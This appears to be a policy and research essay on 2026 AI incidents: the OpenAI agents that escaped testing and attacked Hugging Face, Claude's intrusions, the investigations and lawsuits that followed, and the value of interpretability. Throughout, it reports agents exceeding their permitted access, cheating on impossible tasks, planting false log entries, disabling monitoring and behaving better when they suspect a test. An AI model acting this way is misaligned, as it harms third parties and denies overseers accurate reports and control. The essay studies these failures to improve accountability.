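The successors did much better than Mythos 5, but worse than some other Claude models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore unsure how well the figures reflect behaviour on the real internet. The rates are also probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

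Anthropic attributes the lower rates of biased reasoning to training changes it had made independently of the September diagnosis. It had not been tracking such reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents. Developers can evidently reduce a fault they haven't identified, but they can't count on doing so, and without a diagnosis they wouldn't know to check whether the next model still has it.

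In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the form was a tip to a local police department about a homicide, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. The police needed to know that the tip was false more urgently than they needed to know why a language model had written it. Anthropic responded with another barrier, restricting some kinds of internet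 access during testing.

In September, Anthropic thought the faults behind the intrusions were unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases are a reason for some caution about that view, since a model can do something inappropriate on a real website outside a hacking exercise.

Nearly everything in these explanations comes from Anthropic, the company that built the models. The September account is more credible because it is unflattering to the company, particularly about the decision to leave out the alignment tasks. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The two sides can extend the investigation beyond its initial eight weeks.

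In October, METR published a different piece of work, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August, and the reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review on those terms can't confirm the September diagnosis. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's reading of what the model wrote, but outsiders can't repeat the interpretability work without access to the model's internal state.

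## OpenAI and Hugging Face: what outside investigators and enforcers asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

Anthropic had explained its models' intrusions mostly by itself. OpenAI gave outside researchers access while its own investigation was still running. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had also opened inquiries. The researchers wanted to know what the agents had done and why, but some critics thought enforcers should start with a different question.

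Hugging Face had the most urgent questions. It needed to know who had attacked it, and it needed an event record to find out what they had taken. KQED reported that when Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it was still unclear whether the attackers had reached customer data. OpenAI did not confirm until 20 July that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

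### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they revised their report substantially each time.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

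The investigators could not run the main model behind the attack, a research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the chains of thought, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report points out.

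The researchers found that many of the agents looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, though OpenAI had never set one up. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how this grader worked. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

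Hugging Face had concluded from its own evidence that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Why they attacked hardly matters to Hugging Face, which lost the same data either way, but it matters to OpenAI, because guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

The account of motive also depends on judgement more than any other part of the report does. The researchers had to delegate much of that judgement to GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts for them because they were so long. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that Sol often adopted the attackers' point of view, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. The researchers never caught Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

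### What a root cause would take

OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

The day before it agreed to these terms, METR had published a description of a much larger inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers would need to:

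1. run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
2. read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments
3. interview staff
4. search the training data, with the help of AI classifiers, for similar behaviour
5. ideally, remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes

The purpose would be to learn whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

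At OpenAI, the outside researchers got most of the transcripts and some interviews, but none of the rest. In one interview, an OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them took orders from each other. The outside researchers could not investigate this because it was out of scope.

Even with better access, outside investigators might still not have found a single root cause. Anthropic didn't find one when it searched its own training. But the items on METR's list would at least have let outsiders test the lead about collaboration.

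### Starting with the managers

Princeton University's technology policy centre takes a very different view in its report on the incident, which Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and the limits on what they could do. They argue that an enforcer who starts by asking why the model misbehaved risks accepting the company's claim that the event was new and unexpected, and so making the company's defence for it. They would start by asking who decided what, and treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards.

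Their main evidence is a timeline, which they assembled from OpenAI's own disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Shut nothing down |
| 27 June | A security alert led to agents using an internal tool as a message board | Staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
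| 5 July | Another alert revealed that someone or something had gained administrator access to that tool | Made partial repairs, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 and 20 July | A further alert, then confirmation that its models had attacked Hugging Face | Shut down the research models on 23 July, stopped training and running them on 25 July, and found one copy still active on 29 July |

The timeline covers 64 days, the last 16 of them after the attack. In its June entry, Nguyen and colleagues mistakenly include 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages that METR counted between 8 and 13 July, on a board the agents created after OpenAI had erased an earlier one. The June warning was therefore probably smaller than it looks.

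The July warning is the most damaging to OpenAI. If managers had kept the tests off on 7 July, these agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that week. Nobody needs to understand a neural network to see this, or to ask who approved the restart and what they knew. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) likewise urges the government to examine systemic failures.

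Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they say there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI tried to fix the problem on 5 and 6 July, but agents were misusing the same tool again by 8 July. OpenAI could certainly have controlled the agents by not running them, but the timeline doesn't show whether it could have run them safely.

### Foreseeability

The two approaches conflict most directly over whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. By 5 July, its staff knew that agents would break rules, communicate without permission and reach the internet, and that something had compromised an internal system. But attacking another company went further than this, and OpenAI could argue that nobody expected it.

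Evidence about the models' behaviour can weaken that argument. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended since at least May to set up unauthorised message boards, which helps to show what OpenAI should have expected. METR learned this through an inquiry into what the agents did, and might have found more such evidence if it had been allowed to ask about a wider pattern.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, mentions media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. Managers can be at fault for ignoring a reasonable warning even if it turns out to be wrong, but the case against them would be stronger if the training did cause the behaviour. Only an inquiry like the one METR proposed could establish whether it did.

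Nguyen and colleagues still have reason to worry about how a company might use such an inquiry. OpenAI itself asked METR to add the seventh question, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour, and METR found that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break in the intended way, and a defence lawyer could use this to shift attention to the test. However, METR also pointed to two things OpenAI had chosen to do, which were running tens of thousands of agents at once and giving some of them budgets large enough for several days.

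METR also needs a company's consent to investigate, while an enforcer with a subpoena does not. METR admits that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Whether the repair will work

According to Xinhua, OpenAI plans to isolate its test environments better, restrict internet access and add monitoring. These barriers fit the view that ordinary safeguards failed, and they may well be enough to prevent a repeat of the July attack.

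*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that relies on monitoring needs to know what leads agents to interfere with the monitoring and how often they try.

Isolation is also only a partial fix because GPT-5.6 Sol was already a public product. OpenAI can keep a research model offline, but people use AI agents to act on real websites and files. If training made the model willing to break rules whenever a task seems impossible, a better test environment won't protect its users.

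Enforcers can therefore start with the managers to establish who was at fault in July. Judging whether OpenAI has fixed the problem requires studying the models, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the planned repairs.

### California and the European Commission

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

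The suit relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares.

Bonta uses both kinds of evidence. To show that the promises were false, he describes models that cheat, ignore instructions and try to deceive their monitors. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes these incidents as escapes from containment. If the figures are right, a court could compare them with OpenAI's public statements without learning why any of the agents escaped.

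OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a weak defence on foreseeability, because OpenAI's managers could have expected a problem that every major laboratory had identified. It may still be a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each incident counts as one, eighty incidents would come to $400,000, while counting every user OpenAI misled could produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, and he wants a court order requiring it to change them. To write a useful order, a judge will need an explanation of which changes would work.

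The European Commission has not yet opened a formal case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first gave documents to the Commission's AI Office voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its first round of requests to makers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

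The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The Commission's biggest difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter say the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures.

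METR found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the case for applying the exemption to them looks fairly strong. It looks weaker for the other 5%, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To apply the exemption, the Commission needs to know which model did what, which it can learn from logs.

### Below the reporting threshold

California has a law on reporting AI incidents, SB 53, but officials said that the attack did not meet its threshold. The wording suggests why. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

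- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Harm results from a *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

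Nobody died or was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The last category comes closest to fitting, since it requires no harm and METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. But that research was mostly aimed at fooling an imagined grader. For the incident to qualify, the developer would also have to conclude that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. A state that leaves this judgement to the developer may not learn of the cases it most needs to check.

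US federal law doesn't require companies to report such incidents, as IAPS points out. The EU's AI Act does require makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which companies would report the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The final code kept both, but a company can do the analysis itself.

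Proposals for wider reporting often begin with near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents because reports can reveal new risks, show whether safeguards work and help insurers estimate losses. A report of an escape that harmed nobody can serve all three purposes.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends seven reforms. Each would address a difficulty that came up in this case.

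| Reform | The difficulty after July |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Most earlier escapes apparently stayed private |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The attack happened during an evaluation |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | METR's access depended on OpenAI's consent |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | OpenAI confirmed its role four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
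| Specify which data developers must keep | Some records were missing or incomplete |
| Try out *safe harbours*, which protect companies that report early and candidly | Companies may fear that openness will be used against them |
| Require plans for repairs, check them, and share the lessons | METR could not assess OpenAI's repairs |

The safe harbour is the hardest to reconcile with the Princeton argument. Aviation investigators get candid accounts because Annex 13 keeps safety investigations separate from blame, but an AI company could try to use a safe harbour to escape responsibility for ignoring warnings. A rule that protected the contents of an early report but let enforcers prove the same facts from other evidence might prevent the worst of this. GovAI proposes only a pilot, which seems right because no one knows much about how AI companies would respond.

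### Records for a later explanation

Whichever question investigators start with, they can answer it only if somebody kept the evidence. Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an agent's failure and identify the records that could reveal them. They group these causes into three types. *System factors* come from how a developer built the agent, such as its training data or the software around the model. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did.

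In July the agents knew the attack was out of scope, so the error was mainly in what they decided. The impossible tasks were a contextual factor, and training the agents to collaborate may have been a system factor. Each claim is based on different records.

| Record | What it helps to explain | What METR had |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reasoning and actions, with times | What an agent was trying to do, and in what order | About 1,300 transcripts, mostly with small gaps and without times for individual actions |
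| The state of the tools before, during and after | What the agents could reach and what they changed | A copy of the main message board, made on 20 July |
| Training records and a log of changes | Why the model was inclined to act this way | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| The same version of the model, with its settings | Whether it would do the same again | No access to the main model |

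On 6 July OpenAI replaced the tool that agents had been misusing. This was an ordinary repair, but it erased some of the evidence, including the messages on the agents' earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI had good reason to replace a compromised system quickly, but saving a copy first would have helped anyone trying to establish what its staff could have known before they restarted the tests.

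Developers can also lose evidence by deleting records after a fixed period. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if users broke its rules. A developer that kept records of internal tests for only 30 days would have deleted those from 26 May two days before the alert on 27 June. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, which would be longer in risky settings and could be extended if an investigation needed more time. Because logs can contain private information, they suggest including redacted versions in incident reports and giving investigators the full logs on request.

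Unlike aircraft, agents may alter the records that investigators rely on. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had planted as experiments. The ones it found were small and obvious. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks they probably didn't change the messages significantly, but it can't rule this out. Developers should store logs where agents can't access them.

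Without such records, outsiders may be unable to judge a developer's fix. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public evidence whether the assistant had failed to recognise the malicious instructions or had recognised them and followed them anyway. They say investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and a record of Microsoft's changes to assess whether the fix was adequate.

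For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want developers to be ready to give investigators secure access to the model's internals. Investigators could then re-run the incident and look for the internal features that explain the behaviour. OpenAI's decision to encrypt its research model and keep its own researchers away from it is a sensible precaution. A later investigator could still run the tests that METR could not, as long as OpenAI keeps a usable copy of the model.

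## The four grounds for interpretability research compared

No one has reported looking inside the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the word "interpretability" appears nowhere in METR's 91 pages on the incident or in OpenAI's 51. The investigators still learned a good deal about why the agents attacked, and California sued without waiting for more. After most of the other failures, people also acted without an account of what a trained network had computed. This is discouraging for interpretability research, more so on some grounds than on others, but many of the failures involved much simpler systems than today's language models.

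### Opacity and its critics

The best-known argument for the research comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that many of the risks of generative AI arise because its developers can't see why it does what it does. Without seeing a model's mechanisms, they can't rule out that it will deceive people, and asking it is about as reliable as asking somebody whether they are a terrorist. Amodei wants something like an MRI scan that would find such problems before they do harm. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, though Amodei bet only that a mature version would arrive within five to ten years.

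The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination, and can often achieve that in other ways. The Boeing 787 supports her argument, because the FAA wanted battery fires to be harmless, and a steel box achieved that without a full explanation of the fires.

John Zerilli and colleagues complained that we hold machines to a higher standard than judges and doctors, whose decisions we accept even though nobody can inspect their brains. The complaint is fair for credit scores. It is less convincing for AI agents, because we can roughly predict how a doctor will behave in a new situation from long experience with other people, and we have little such experience with models. Every copy of a model also has the same blind spots, whereas one doctor's strange blind spot is unlikely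 to be shared by all the others.

The table gives the cases that tell most strongly for and against interpretability on each ground.

| Ground | Most in favour | Most against | Cheaper evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectification | The Therac-25's second software fault | Claude's intrusions | Re-runs with one thing changed |
| Licensing | The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a good sign | The Boeing 787 | Disclosure, wider tests and proof that a barrier works |
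| Liability | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Benavides v. Tesla | Logs and company documents |
| Contestability | Dun & Bradstreet Austria | The Dutch childcare benefits scandal | The person's own file, and re-runs with corrected data |

### Rectification

A developer who has seen only a system's behaviour may fix the wrong thing, or fix the one failure they saw and miss related ones. The Therac-25's second fault is the best precedent for examining a system's internals. Nobody could reproduce the fault, so no causal test was possible, and AECL found it by reading the code. A neural network has no code that engineers could read in the same way, so they would need interpretability to find a fault like this.

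Claude's intrusions are the fairest test of whether interpretability can yet explain an AI failure. Anthropic had the models, the tools and the people who built the tools, but its new diagnosis rested mainly on resampling and on comparing the models' own answers. Anthropic also asked its research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model said it would not proceed against real targets, but in 210 of those it carried on with its task, usually arguing that the targets were simulated. The autoencoder, one of the interpretability tools, gave a stable sign of rationalising in 10 of those 210 answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

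That contrast is encouraging, but an answer in which the model stops contains no excuses, so the tool may just have been describing the text. A signal that appears in 5% of the relevant answers is also a weak basis for a repair.

Cheaper methods might also have prevented some of the harm. OpenAI now runs a monitor on its models' written reasoning, but the monitor wasn't running when Hugging Face was breached. Henry quotes OpenAI's claim that it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the breach.

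Reading a model's internals can be the more efficient option when there is too much text to read. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further incidents after finding the fourth, it first scanned them for signs of internet access and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A *probe*, a simple detector that looks for a particular pattern in a model's internal state, can run while the model works and takes far less compute than having a second model read everything.

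Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers tested three open models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They derived an internal signal for it from simple code examples, then checked what the signal meant by finding the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. The probes caught some cheating that was missed by monitors that read the models' written reasoning.

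Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. Still, the result suggests a modest use for these tools in repairs. A developer could use the probes to find impossible or broken tasks and fix them before training continues, without knowing how the network represents cheating. Tasks like these played a part in both the Hugging Face attack and Claude's intrusions. The probes help the developer locate a problem, but most of the explanation has to come from other methods.

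### Licensing

A regulator deciding whether to approve a system has no failure to replay, so interpretability suits licensing better than it first appears. The pneumonia model is the best example. More testing on past records would have confirmed its dangerous rule about asthma, but the developers caught the rule because they could read what the model had learned.

Amodei describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a language model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong with it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

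Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later automated this kind of exercise by having AI agents investigate a model that its makers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the natural language autoencoder did better than those using the baseline methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is useful for outside inspectors, who may not get that data (METR didn't at OpenAI). They would still need access to the model's internal state, which companies also guard closely.

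Both exercises were easier than licensing in one important way. The investigators knew that the model had a flaw, so they could keep looking until they found it. A regulator doesn't know whether a model has a flaw, and has to decide what it means when a search finds nothing.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says he used to see interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He now thinks that people who argue this are strict about the weaknesses of behavioural tests and lenient about their own tools' weaknesses. These tools describe a model's internal state with some error. Networks also represent more concepts than they have neurons, which makes the concepts hard to separate. And a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't easily rule out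 having missed it.

Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect any current method to provide it for AI systems far more capable than people, though he is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it is likely to miss different things from the others.

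His objection is much more damaging to licensing than to rectification. To get a licence, a developer has to show that a model has no dangerous faults of a certain kind anywhere, whereas an investigator looking into an incident needs evidence for only one claim about one event.

A more modest use of interpretability is to make ordinary tests more informative. Henry describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test. The researchers then looked for directions in its internal state that seemed to represent this suspicion. Some were simply the difference between its state after reading that a scenario was fictional and after reading that it was real. When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. It misbehaved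 in 0% to 5% of cases with most settings, and in up to 8% or 9% with some directions. Steering in random directions had neither effect, so the result wasn't just damage from altering the network.

A regulator who saw only the first result would have thought the model safer than it was. The steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even if that is right, the original score of zero overstated how well the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test. This is probably the best evidence so far that licensing needs interpretability, and obtaining it didn't require anything close to a full account of the network.

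The Boeing 787 case is evidence against the need for an explanation, but a barrier like the 787's steel box works only when the regulator knows what the barrier has to contain. That is much harder to specify for an AI agent with internet access.

In 2025, Amodei did not want governments to mandate interpretability tests, because nobody could say what such a law should require companies to do. He preferred a rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. Disclosure takes little effort, and the 737 MAX shows how useful it can be. The FAA's specialists would probably have demanded a special review of MCAS if Boeing had fully described it to them.

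### Liability

Interpretability could help most in court against a company that says nobody could have discovered the fault.

The dispute over OpenAI and Hugging Face comes closest to needing interpretability research. If OpenAI's training taught its agents to take orders from each other, the attack was easier to foresee. But an investigator would learn whether it did mainly from the training records, or by retraining a model without the suspect tasks. So even this case is a stronger argument for giving investigators access to training than for interpretability research.

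Benavides v. Tesla is the clearest evidence that plaintiffs can win without proving how an AI system works internally. The plaintiffs won with logs and evidence of what Tesla had said and known, though their own experts could not say for certain why the car failed to brake. The new European presumptions will further reduce the need for such proof.

A lawyer who did have a finding from inside a model would also have to persuade people who can't check it, whereas the jury in Miami could watch a video of what the car had detected. In the discussion below Nanda's post, a commenter who works on controlling untrustworthy AI doubted that such evidence would convince others that a model was deceptive. An opposing expert could cite Anthropic's warning that its autoencoder can invent content. The expert could also cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, recalled by Henry, in which a neuron seemed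 to encode one simple concept but the pattern did not hold on a different dataset.

Insurers might use a shared mechanism to decide whether many similar losses count as one event, but only if the policy makes the mechanism relevant.

### Contestability

Amodei says some AI models are too opaque for lenders to use legally, since the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions. He expects companies to pay for interpretability where explanations are valuable, and says Anthropic will try to sell it to them.

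The legal obstacle is real, but interpretability may not remove it. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that a formula alone is not a sufficient explanation. An account of a network's circuits would be even less useful to a refused customer. Lenders in the United States and elsewhere face different rules, but their applicants also need reasons they can understand and answer.

CK's case is also the best argument for looking inside the model, because the reasons CK received did not fit the refusal. An internal signal might expose a false reason when re-runs can't, for instance if the model has inferred a customer's ethnicity. For most customers, though, a correct copy of their file and a re-run of the decision would be cheaper and easier to base an argument on.

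Contestability is the weakest of the four grounds for interpretability research because it depends so much on who can reverse a decision. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents with a perfect explanation of the model would still have faced courts that thought the law required them to repay everything.

### The field at the end of 2026

Researchers themselves have moved away from explaining whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure whether its methods helped. Nanda opened a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which he cited as an influence on this change. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports Nanda's view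 that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

The team acknowledged that the tools could do little with the failures people care about most. Henry quotes the team's judgement that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. The July 2026 incidents involved all of these.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey explains that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal states into text looks more promising. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. With 2027 a few weeks away, Anthropic seems some distance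 from the goal Amodei described.

Part of the difficulty is the amount of output. At each token (a word or part of a word), a *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's internal state into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or other matters irrelevant to safety.

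Researchers there tried averaging the model's internal state over a whole turn of conversation before looking for features. In one example, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The usual method mostly found features for digits and arithmetic, while the averaged method found a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an investigator would want to know. A model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But they identified a particular turn among ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the usual features, because averaging loses detail. An investigator would need that detail to find exactly where an agent's reasoning went wrong.

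Some researchers still think the larger project can succeed. Henry describes an essay in which Goodfire claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The company calls its audits preliminary, and its one graph of a trillion-parameter model covers a hand-picked slice. If full audits confirm the claim, the retreat at Google DeepMind and Anthropic may have been premature. OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

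### When neither words nor tests can be trusted

Much of the more easily obtained evidence in these cases depends on the system behaving in a replay as it did in the incident, which may not remain true. When Airbus simulated the Qantas flight, the software did what it had done in the air. A language model may recognise a replay as a test and behave better than it did in the real incident. Resampling would then show the developer only how the model behaves when it treats the situation as a test.

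A developer can cope with this as long as the model's written reasoning is informative. Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in its tests, but it also wrote that they looked like tests, which warned the researchers not to take the result at face value. Mythos 5's written reasoning was misleading, and re-runs revealed this. In each case, one kind of evidence, written reasoning or behaviour, made up for the weakness of the other. The argument for interpretability gets much stronger if both fail in the same model, because an investigator would then have little evidence beyond the damage and the model's internal state.

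Written reasoning is already becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Claude incidents. The monitors would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The company's live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

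The problem with tests is somewhat less serious. Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal the risk of the intrusions, but Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution. That gap is a reason to write better tests, and Anthropic has added some. It would be more worrying if a model passed those tests because it recognised them and never mentioned it. The autoencoder's findings suggest that this could happen, since Opus 4.6 sometimes registered a test without saying so.

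Interpretability might fail under the same conditions. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A developer could accidentally cause a similar failure by rewarding a model for not triggering a probe. Isolation and limits on what an agent can do would still be useful, because they don't depend on interpreting the model correctly. But they restrict useful agents as well as dangerous ones, and customers want agents that can act on real websites.

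If developers wait to build interpretability tools until they can no longer trust a model's words or its behaviour in tests, they may find it hard to build ones they can trust. Researchers can currently compare a tool's reading of a model's internals with what the model wrote and what it did in re-runs, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They learn from these comparisons when the tool's readings are accurate and when they are made up.
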